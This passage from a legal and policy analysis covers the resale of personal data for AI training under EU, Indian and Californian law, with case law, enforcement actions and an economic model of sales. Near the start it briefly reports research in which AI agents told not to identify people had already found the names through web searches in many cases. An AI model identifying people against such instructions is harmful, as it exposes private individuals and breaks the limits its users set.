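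The result is less reassuring about an archive like Spirit's, because the search data was in pieces of three records or fewer, while the airline's records remain linked to one another. The researchers also used only public information, not a recipient's own search logs or advertising data. Many buyers would have little such data to compare with an archive, but Google has a great deal, so the protection from removing names depends heavily on Google's promise not to use that data.

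The work needed to re-identify people also protects them less than it used to. In an earlier test that d'Entremont and colleagues describe, researchers spent 170 hours trying to identify 500 patients in a clinical report and got six doubtful matches. The search-data team needed about three hours, or €105 of labour, for each confirmed match, and concluded that this would not deter an attacker.

A contract can forbid deliberate attempts to identify people, but it may also happen by accident. When Britain's statistics office asked its own staff to find people in census results, 59 of their 81 claims were about family and friends. A former Spirit employee who now works for an AI company might recognise a colleague from one message about an operation. AI agents can also identify people unintentionally. When Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell to 22%, but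 in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it through web searches.

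## Purpose limits in European data-protection law

In the United States, the law protected the people in OkCupid's photos and Spirit's emails only if a company had broken a promise or a specific statute covered their case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, puts the burden on whoever wants to use the data. As Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019), the GDPR treats the use of personal data as illegal unless it has a sound basis, and its protections continue when data passes from one company to another. It covers employees as well as customers.

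European data-protection law's most important rule for resale is purpose limitation, which bars an organisation that collects personal data for stated purposes from using it in ways incompatible with them. Suppose a dating app in Ireland sells 400,000 members' profile photos, with their ages, to a company that trains face-recognition software for shops. The app had told members that it used photos to show their profiles and suggest matches.

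### Stating the purpose

Article 5(1)(b) requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" when data is collected. The app's stated purposes meet this requirement. In 2013, a group of European regulators listed "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague, so a line about sharing photos with "technology partners" would probably not have covered this sale.

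If the app had said from the start that it sold photos to face-recognition developers, the sale would have been one of the original purposes. The app would still have needed a legal basis for it, and members could have chosen another app. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the basic principles, including purpose limitation, continue to apply after someone consents.

### The compatibility test

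A holder that wants to use data for a new purpose can ask for consent, or rely on a law that permits the use for an important public objective. Otherwise, the new purpose has to be compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, and all of them count against the dating app:

- The link between the purposes: helping people find a partner has almost nothing to do with recognising shoppers.
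- The context of collection: members gave the photos to a service they trusted with their private lives.
- The nature of the data: a face is hard to change, and membership of some dating apps reveals a person's sexual orientation.
- The possible consequences: the software could help shops to identify people, including members.
- Safeguards such as encryption or coding: these protect the files in transit, but a photo without a name still shows the face.

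The regulation's list of five factors isn't exhaustive and doesn't assign them weights. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in *Digi* (C-77/21) in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customers' data into a test database after a technical fault and left it there. An ethical hacker accessed the database about 18 months later. The Court said the five factors reflect the need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, so that the new use does not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. Fixing faults in a service customers subscribe to could meet that standard, but Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and repairs required.

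*Digi* concerned a company using its own data to keep its service running. Customers are much less likely to expect a sale to an unrelated buyer, so the ruling suggests that few commercial resales would pass the same test.

Software cannot easily judge whether two purposes are incompatible. Van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, turned the purpose rules into formal logic that a data-sharing system can run, but their system still asks a privacy expert to decide such questions. It records the answers and makes them expire so that someone has to review them. The researchers also note that ordinary access controls check a request once, before anyone opens the file, and do not control what the recipient does next.

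### Two companies, two legal bases

The seller and the buyer each use the data, so each needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. According to an explanatory paragraph in the regulation, a use compatible with the original purpose needs no basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. On the usual reading, this applies only to the company that collected the data, so the buyer, as a new holder, needs its own basis.

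Without consent, both would probably rely on "legitimate interests". This basis applies only if the company or someone else has a legitimate interest, the use is necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

The Court of Justice applied this test to a sale in October 2024. The Dutch tennis federation had sold members' details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company. The Dutch data-protection authority fined it €525,000 and argued that a purely commercial interest could never be legitimate. The Court rejected that argument but held that the disclosure had to be strictly necessary, and observed that the federation could have told its members and asked them first. It left the Dutch court to consider whether members would have expected their data to reach a gambling company.

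The dating app could also have asked its members before selling their data. Its sale had already failed the compatibility test, and a legitimate interest cannot fix that. The buyer has an interest in better software, but it could recruit paid volunteers, as Sony did, and members would have strong objections to weigh against that interest.

### Notice from a company the person never met

The app must tell members about a new purpose before using their photos for it. The buyer has a separate duty under Article 14, which covers data that a company did not get from the person it describes. The buyer must tell each member within a month who it is, what it is doing with the photos, its legal basis, where it got them, and how to object or complain.

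There are four exceptions. The buyer need not give notice if:

- the person already has the information
- giving it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the use
- a law expressly requires the company to obtain or disclose the data, and includes safeguards
- professional secrecy forbids it.

A buyer of training data would want the second. The face-recognition company might say that it received no email addresses, but the app has them and could forward a message to everyone at very little cost.

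Poland's data-protection authority tested this exception in 2019, when it fined the business-information company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had taken details of several million people from public registers. It emailed a notice to the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had, but only posted one on its website for the rest because letters would have cost too much. More than 12,000 of the people it emailed, over an eighth, objected, which helps to explain why a buyer might prefer not to notify people directly.

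People can also ask the seller who received their data. In 2023, in a case about Austria's postal company, the Court of Justice held that a person who asks is generally entitled to the recipients' names, not just a description such as "business customers". If the app deletes a photo at a member's request, it must normally tell each buyer. No one owed the people in OkCupid's photos this much, but these protections depend on the app keeping a record of its buyers and on the member knowing to ask.

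### Health, genetic and biometric data

Article 9 forbids the use of certain sensitive data, including health data, genetic data, data about sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a particular person, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a company that has passed every earlier test can still be barred from using the data.

A photo becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify someone, for example by turning the face into a list of numbers. The buyer might argue that it uses the photos only for training and never tries to identify a member. This argument has some merit because the definition depends on purpose. But the training teaches software to tell these faces apart, and regulators are unlikely to accept that this has nothing to do with identification. If membership in the app reveals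 sexual orientation, selling the photos also discloses sensitive data.

In practice, both companies would need members' explicit consent. An exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" would be a weak defence for photos that only other members could see.

### If the buyer were a medical research body

The buyer might instead be a university hospital that wants to find out whether software can spot acromegaly, a hormone disorder that slowly alters the face. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers use suitable safeguards, such as coding the records and taking no more data than they need.

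| Question | Face-recognition company | University hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new purpose compatible? | No | Presumed so, with safeguards |
| What legal basis might the buyer have? | Legitimate interests, with a weak case | A public task set by law, or legitimate interests |
| Must the buyer notify members? | Yes | Yes, unless it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research |
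| Can it use sensitive data without explicit consent? | Almost certainly not | Yes, if EU or national law provides for such research |

In the last row, the hospital's position depends on the country, because the research exception in Article 9 applies only through a law that has its own safeguards, and national laws differ. The app still has to justify its part in the deal and tell members about it. Changing the buyer therefore removes the biggest obstacle but does not automatically make the sale lawful.

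Much therefore depends on what counts as research. The GDPR's explanatory text includes privately funded research and technological development, so a face-recognition company could call its own work research. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, took the narrower view that research should aim to increase society's knowledge and not mainly serve private interests. The European Commission later tried to add a definition to the GDPR, but the member states removed it from an early draft. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal.

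### Data with codes in place of names

If the app sold coded answers to its personality questionnaire instead of photos, it would matter whether the answers were still personal data for the buyer. The Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) that the same data can be personal data for one party and not for another.

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court ruled that comments expressing someone's opinion are information about that person, and that coded data remains personal for the agency, which can link the codes to names. But the data may not be personal for a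 recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

This ruling helps buyers more than sellers. The Court judged the duty to inform people from the agency's position when it collected the comments, so the agency should have named Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. A dating app would likewise have to disclose its buyers. But a buyer of coded answers might owe members nothing under the GDPR if it could not identify them. Language models make re-identification cheap, so it is harder for a buyer to show that it cannot identify members.

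### Selling a customer database to pay a debt

The compatibility problem is different in a court-ordered sale, because the sale serves a creditor rather than the company. In C-693/22, a Polish court asked whether a bailiff could sell a company's database of online-platform users, without their consent, to pay a debt.

In February 2024, Priit Pikamäe, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion that selling the data to pay a creditor was incompatible with the purpose for which the company had collected it. In his view, the sale could still go ahead under a national law on enforcing civil claims if it was necessary and proportionate, which meant weighing the creditor's right to payment against the users' right to data protection. The Court never gave a judgment in the case, so his reasoning is not binding.

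His approach, like the American rules for bankruptcy sales, leaves the decision to a national court. But the court would have to check proportionality whatever the privacy policy said, so a business-transfer clause like 23andMe's would not remove the need for that check.

### Models trained on unlawfully used data

The face-recognition company might finish training its model before anyone complains, then license it to a chain of shops. In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, considered whether unlawful training affects later use of a model.

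The answer depends first on whether the model itself contains personal data. The Board treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person from it, or of obtaining such data by questioning it, is insignificant. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice obviously fails. For other models, the developer has to produce evidence. The Board then describes three situations:

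1. The model contains personal data and the developer uses it. Regulators decide in each case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
2. The model contains personal data and another company uses it. That company should have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully.
3. The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR does not then apply to the model's operation, so the earlier illegality does not carry over, although any new personal data that users put in is covered.

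The chain of shops is in the second situation. It should ask where the face images came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. The Board expects a deeper check when the risks are higher, but does not say exactly how deep. A licensee that accepts a one-line assurance about a face-recognition model would be taking a considerable risk. Still, this duty to check is a real advance on the American deception rule, which placed no comparable duty on Clarifai's customers.

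The third situation is more troubling for data subjects. A company that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous can continue to profit from it, unless a regulator acts on the original training. The Board says regulators can fine the developer and order it to erase the unlawfully processed data or, in some cases, the whole model.

### Purpose limits for the model itself

The university hospital could cause a similar problem without breaking the law. If its model is anonymous, the hospital could sell it to an insurer that wants to guess applicants' health from their photos. The GDPR would apply to the applicants' photos, but not to the decision to turn a research model into an insurance tool.

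The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that European law doesn't adequately limit what trained models can be used for. They would require whoever trains a model to define its purpose beforehand, and would allow the model to be used only for that purpose, even if the training data was anonymous. Their concern is the power a model gives its owner. If volunteers share their data to help doctors, and the data is used to train a model that predicts illness from a face, an insurer that obtains the model could apply it to millions of people who were never in the training data. The volunteers couldn't prevent this by withdrawing.

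This account is persuasive for a model like the hospital's, which does one thing. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the developer does not know most of its uses in advance. A stated purpose as broad as "answering questions" would permit nearly everything, and a narrow list would forbid harmless new uses. Another objection is that the EU's AI Act already imposes duties according to how a system is used, and classes some insurance and hiring systems as high-risk. But the Act mostly regulates those uses regardless of what the training data was originally for.

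A purpose limit on models would also be difficult to enforce, because the legal purpose could be lost when people copy a model, as the non-commercial condition on Microsoft's face dataset often was. The limit would probably work best on companies that license their models, since a regulator can ask both sides for the contract. It could also borrow the GDPR's compatibility test, so that a hospital could reuse its model for a related disease without starting again.

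### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, parts of which would make it easier to train AI on personal data. None of its changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission once Parliament has its own position.

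KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the main provisions of the Council's text:

- Article 88bis would say that a company may process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests. Safeguards and the existing right to object would apply whatever the legal basis.
- Sensitive data could remain in training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.
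- The definition of personal data would stay the same. But a new Article 25a would say that coded data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. If that party passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again.

The Council has changed its position on AI training. In April 2026 Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states had rejected the Commission's version of the provision, then called Article 88c. The Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) record Denmark's complaint that, without the provision, there was little real simplification left for AI. By October it had returned under a new number.

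The member states rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data. Under that proposal, data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 25a restores part of the proposal, mostly following *EDPS v SRB*. A developer that buys coded chat archives would probably benefit more from Article 25a than from Article 88bis, because the developer might fall outside the GDPR altogether.

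The privacy group noyb considers Article 88bis a disaster. In its statement of 23 October 2026, noyb says that AI companies' interests would automatically override people's rights, including the rights of people who have never been their customers, and calls this a "digital expropriation". KIberblick disagrees, because legitimate interests always involve weighing the company's interest against the individual's. This reading better fits the reference to the existing legal basis. But noyb has a point about the safeguards, which mostly repeat duties companies already have. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission's version had promised an "unconditional right to object". Under the existing right, a company can sometimes refuse. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that an objection under either right may come too late if the developer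 has already trained the model.

The reform would change less for the dating app than one might expect from the debate over it. Article 88bis concerns the legal basis for AI training, not the compatibility of purposes, so the app would still have to justify the sale. The exception for incidental sensitive data also would not help a company that deliberately bought images of faces for facial recognition.

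The final text could look quite different. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, so February now looks optimistic. Rudl also reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against the Council's text, whereas noyb says that Germany supported it. The two accounts may be compatible, because Germany's reported objections concerned cookies and trade secrets rather than AI training.

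### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has neither a compatibility test nor a general legitimate-interests basis. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that it allows processing with consent, under section 6, or for the "legitimate uses" in section 7, which include state benefits, legal obligations, medical emergencies, disasters and some employment purposes, but not selling data or training AI. An Indian dating app would therefore need its members' consent for the sale to the face-recognition company, and could not argue that the new purpose was close enough to the old one. This is simpler than the European rule and often stricter. But the Act exempts research that meets official standards and is not used to make decisions about particular people, and it does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, which leaves developers a good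 deal of material. Its main duties for companies begin in May 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly India will enforce it.

### What European authorities have done

No European authority appears to have fined a company for selling personal data to an AI developer. The closest case is a warning that Italy's data-protection authority gave the publisher GEDI in November 2024. GEDI had agreed to supply OpenAI with content from its newspapers, and the authority said that sharing the newspapers' archives for training would probably break the GDPR. The archives contained information, some of it sensitive, about very many people who had not been properly informed. GEDI said it had not yet handed anything over.

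A few months earlier, Ireland's authority took X to court, and X agreed to stop training its chatbot, Grok, on posts that European users had published over about three months in 2024. X had collected the posts itself, so this was a secondary use and not clearly a sale. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI more than €90 million in total over its database of faces. Clearview took the photos from the web without buying them, and has disputed that the GDPR applies to it.

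Fines for ordinary resale are more common. In 2024, France's data-protection authority fined Foriou €310,000 and Hubside.Store €525,000 for marketing to people whose details they had bought from data brokers. Both companies should have checked that those people had given valid consent. A regulator could make the same argument against a buyer of training data.

Norway imposed the largest recent penalty on a recipient of shared data on 2 October 2026, when it fined the advertising company Xandr for using data about people on Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay and bisexual men. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) lists violations of the rules on legal basis and on sensitive data. Kaldestad (2026), in *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint*, gives the fine as 92 million kroner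 and credits the Norwegian Consumer Council with uncovering the practice. Norway had already fined Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing the data.

noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) dates its complaint against Xandr to 2020, which means that the case took six years. According to Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, Xandr deleted records during the investigation. The authority also calculated the maximum fine from Xandr's own turnover, which capped it at €20 million. The GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, and for Xandr's owner, Microsoft, that would have been billions. Xandr had three weeks to appeal, as Chen (2026) noted in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*.

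## California's rules on selling personal data

California generally allows a company to sell personal data unless the person objects, whereas European law requires the company to justify the sale beforehand. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, stronger provisions followed in 2023, and newer state laws have added duties for data brokers and AI developers.

### What counts as a sale

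Under the Act, a business sells personal information if it rents, discloses or otherwise makes the information available to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". The legislature did not define valuable consideration, as IAPP pointed out before the law took effect. California's attorney general read the term broadly in a 2022 case against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which had let other companies track shoppers on its website in return for analytics and advertising benefits rather than money. Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle.

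On this reading, a start-up sells its support tickets if it gives them to an AI company in exchange for free software, but not if it gives them away for nothing. OkCupid's handover to Clarifai would be hard to classify under this law, because the founders' shares stood to gain value although the dating site itself received nothing.

The Act covers a for-profit business if it has annual revenue above about $26.6 million; buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 residents or households; or makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Many start-ups fall below all three thresholds, but one whose final-year revenue comes mostly from selling its archive might meet the third.

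### The right to opt out

A resident can tell a business to stop selling their data, and the business has 15 working days to comply. A business needs permission before it sells the data of children under 16. People can also set their browser to send the request to every site they visit, and from January 2027 browser makers must offer this setting.

Companies don't always honour these requests. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforces these laws alongside the attorney general. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, describes a $910,986 settlement with Polaris, which had ignored browser signals and had a "Decline All" button on its website that set off a Meta tracker. The same month, Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million and change its practices, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

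California, unlike most states, gives workers the same rights as customers. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists a case in which the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025, partly because it had not told job applicants about their rights. An airline dispatcher in Los Angeles could therefore tell her employer not to sell her messages, though she would have to think of doing so before the sale. The employer could not lawfully punish her for opting out.

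### What the Act leaves out

A transfer is not a sale if the data is an asset in a merger, bankruptcy or similar deal that gives the buyer control of all or part of the business. The buyer must respect opt-outs people made with the previous owner, and must notify people before using their data in a way that materially conflicts with the promises made to them when they provided it. This exception fits the purchase of 23andMe, which continued as a business, but it fits Google's purchase from Spirit much less well because Google is taking the airline's records without running the airline.

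Google probably does not need the merger exception, because the Act does not apply to de-identified data. A company relying on this exclusion must take reasonable steps to prevent anyone from linking the data to a person, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and bind recipients to the same rules. The dispatcher's opt-out would have no effect on a de-identified copy of her messages.

The Act also excludes publicly available information, such as government records and material people have made public themselves. The digest of the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2023) also lists lawfully obtained, truthful information about matters of public concern. The exclusion does not cover biometric data a business collected without the person's knowledge. The Act might therefore not cover a résumé someone posted on an open website, but it would cover a face scan secretly made from the résumé's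 photo.

### Uses that people would expect

The text in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act* bars a business from using data for purposes "incompatible with the disclosed purpose" without notifying the person. Notice alone is a weak limit, but a 2023 regulation also requires consent unless the purpose fits what the person would reasonably expect or is compatible with the context in which the business collected the data.

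The regulation lists factors such as the person's relationship with the business, the kind of data, and how clearly the business disclosed the purpose. For example, someone using a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location. In 2025 the attorney general applied the purpose limit to Healthline, a health-information website that had shared article titles with advertisers, including some that suggested the reader had a particular illness. Healthline paid $1.55 million.

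This is the closest California comes to the European test. A dating app would struggle to show that its members expected it to sell their photos for face recognition. But because clear disclosure is one of the factors, a company can strengthen its case by disclosing the sale prominently, as it can under the federal deception rule.

### How the Delete Act works

A person can opt out only with a company they know about. The Delete Act of 2023 addresses this problem for data brokers, which it defines as businesses that knowingly collect and sell the personal information of people they have no direct relationship with. One example is SalesIntel, which offered more than 200 million professional contacts and predictions about people's career changes, according to CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026).

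OkCupid and 23andMe would fall outside this definition when selling what their own users gave them, because those users chose to deal with them. But a company that also sells details about its customers that it got elsewhere can be a broker for that data. A firm that buys and resells start-ups' chat archives would probably have to register if the archives contained Californians' personal data, but a firm that only introduces the seller to a buyer might not have to.

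The state's deletion system is called DROP, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. It works as follows:

1. Each broker registers by 31 January of the year after it does business as a broker, and pays a fee.
2. A resident proves that they live in California, then enters details such as an email address and phone number. They can add the advertising ID of their phone or the identification number of their car.
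3. DROP turns these details into hashes, scrambled codes that brokers can compare with their own records without seeing the details of people they have no data about.
4. Since 1 August 2026, every broker has had to collect the new requests at least once every 45 days and look for matches.
5. The broker then has 45 days to delete the matching data, or to opt the person out of sales if it cannot confirm the match, and reports the result.
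6. The broker keeps checking. If it acquires the person's data again, it must delete it on the next cycle, and it may not sell new data about them, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse explains.

A deletion can take 90 days because of the two 45-day periods. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a new law, AB 883, will require brokers to check every 30 days. Brokers can keep public records and anything the person gave them directly.

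### Requests and fines

CalPrivacy (2026) counted 581 registered brokers in June 2026, the most since the registry began in 2020. By early October there were more than 650, and over 550,000 people had signed up for DROP, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of those people, 99% had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100.

The figures are impressive for a system that had been processing requests for about two months, since few people could have written to 100 companies themselves. But the participants are about 1.4% of Californians, and the figures are based on what brokers report. Independent audits, which could check those reports, start in 2028. The figures also exclude brokers that never registered.

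Data brokers face fines of $200 a day for failing to register and $200 a day per request for failing to delete data. Fenwick notes that the deletion fine also applies to unregistered brokers. Fines have so far been much smaller than these rates might suggest. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker paid $36,400 for registering late, equal to 182 days at the daily rate. Six of the eight companies in the agency's decisions from January to August 2026 were brokers, but the duty to process DROP requests was too new to account for most of those cases.

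### One person's data before and after a resale

Suppose Elena Park of Fresno uses a running app. On 1 September 2026 the app's operator sells her name, email address and running routes to a registered broker, and on 1 October the broker sells them to an AI developer. All three companies are large enough for the Consumer Privacy Act to cover them.

If Park had opted out in July, the app could not have made the sale, so neither buyer would have got her data from it. If she waits until November, the result depends on which request she makes and to whom.

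| Her request in November | The app's copy | The broker's copy | The developer's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opts out with the app | Stays, but the app can't sell it again | Stays | Stays |
| Asks the app to delete it | Goes | Goes if the app passes on the request | Goes if the broker passes it on too |
| Uses DROP | Stays | Goes, usually within 90 days | Stays, unless the developer is also a broker |
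| Asks the developer to delete it | Stays | Stays | Stays if the developer refuses, which it can do until 2027 |

The app has to pass a user's deletion request on to anyone who bought her data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An opt-out reaches existing buyers only if they received the data after she made the request and before the app acted on it.

The last row changes on 1 January 2027. Businesses have not had to delete data they obtained from someone other than the consumer, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). A new law, SB 923, will require them to delete this data on request, subject to the Act's other exceptions. Park would still need to know which developer to ask, but the Act entitles her to learn only the categories of companies that bought her data, not their names.

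None of these requests clearly applies to a model that the developer has already trained. Since 2025 the Act has provided that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. Park could use this provision if the model repeated her email address, but it would help her much less if the model had only learned from her routes how far people like to run.

### What brokers and developers must disclose

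Two newer laws could help people like Park find out where their data went. SB 361 requires brokers to say in their yearly registration whether they sold data to, or shared it with, a generative AI developer in the past year. A wrong answer can cost a broker $200 for each day it stays in the registry, even if the mistake was honest.

CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says that some brokers have already given incorrect information. It describes a hypothetical broker that sells location-based contact lists to a start-up "designing the fastest chatbot on the market", and tells the broker to ask whether the start-up counts as a generative AI developer.

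The answer is hard to interpret because the question is only about who the buyer is. A broker might have to answer yes because it sold a mailing list to Google's advertising business, even if Google has no plan to train on the list. It might answer no after selling an archive to a middleman who resells it to an AI laboratory. Park also can't learn from a yes which developer bought the data or whether hers was included.

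Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information.

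The first summaries were vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from users and trainers, synthetic data, and "data that we partner with third parties to access". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions licensed datasets and datasets the company commissioned. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary". Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to do the same.

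A former Spirit employee could not tell from summaries like these whether her messages were in a model's training data, and asking the company directly may not help. Researchers at two Californian universities sent access requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the replies addressed their question about training data, according to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

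### Objections about cost

Businesses have complained about the cost of these rules from the start. A 2019 study for the attorney general estimated that companies might spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the Consumer Privacy Act. Rattigan reports in *A Compliance Wave Is Coming* that state officials warned one missed deletion cycle could in theory cost a broker $1.5 billion. At $200 per request per day for 45 days, a fine that large would require about 167,000 unprocessed requests. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*, industry representatives sent CalPrivacy a letter asking it to limit enforcement during DROP's first year.

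The $1.5 billion figure is a poor guide to what a broker will pay, because a broker can avoid the fine by processing the list, and the agency's settlements have been modest. In response to criticism of SB 923, the agency says that Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already require the same deletions, so companies that comply there have little new to do. The stronger complaint is that small brokers have to build a matching system even if they have few Californians in their files.

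Industry defeated a stricter proposal. In 2026 the legislature passed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of sensitive data, including precise location. Advertising groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it (MediaPost, *Ad Groups Seek Veto Of California Bill Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data*, 2026). Newsom vetoed the bill, calling a "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Each Californian therefore still has to object personally to stop most sales of their data.

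### Objections about free speech

Data sellers can argue that selling information is speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Vermont had allowed other buyers to use the same records, so the law singled out one kind of speaker. California's opt-out is easier to defend because it applies to buyers generally and lets individuals choose whether to stop the sale of their data.

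Elon Musk's xAI argues against AB 2013 on different grounds, saying the state cannot force it to describe how it builds its chatbot, Grok. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries describe a product factually and help people compare systems and judge their likely biases. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that courts should review rules requiring accurate commercial disclosures less strictly.

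In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine similar laws elsewhere.

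xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger if California wanted a list of every dataset. Against the summaries that developers have actually published, it is hard to see what a rival could learn. But a state that defends the law by stressing how little it requires will find it harder to demand the names of sellers later.

### A possible federal override

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides California's rules on selling personal data, but Congress has considered overriding state laws. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill, would have replaced most state privacy laws with national rules. CalPrivacy opposed it because it would have barred states from adding stronger protections, and the bill failed. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision 99 to 1.

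In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to identify state laws that force AI developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules on AI. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met Trump in September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation.

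An override limited to AI would probably threaten AB 2013 first and leave the opt-out and DROP in place. A federal privacy law could replace all three. Its effect on people like Park would depend mainly on whether it gave them a way to reach brokers they have never heard of.

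## Why holders of data sell it

A company can sell its customer database and keep using it. Economists call such a good nonrival because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, which people can eat only once, with a million labelled images, which any number of companies can use at the same time to train software.

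The holder of a database still has the data after selling a copy, so almost any price above the cost of cleaning and copying it is a gain, unless the sale causes trouble later. Taylor (2004), in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information*, reports that brokers at the time sold targeted mailing lists for about $150 per 1,000 names, or 15 cents a name. A broker could sell the same names to someone else the next day.

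Later copies of a dataset may sell for less than the first. If only one AI laboratory has an airline's messages, its agents may learn something that rivals' agents do not. Three laboratories with the same messages gain no advantage over one another, so each may offer less. A seller therefore has to choose between one exclusive sale and several cheaper ones.

### A simple model of a sale

All the amounts in this model are in dollars per person in the dataset. The holder sells if

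r > c + F + P

where r is the price, c is the cost of cleaning and copying the data, F is the future business the holder expects to lose by selling, and P is the expected penalty. A 1% chance of a $30 fine, for example, makes P 0.3.

Society gains from the sale only if

v > c + h

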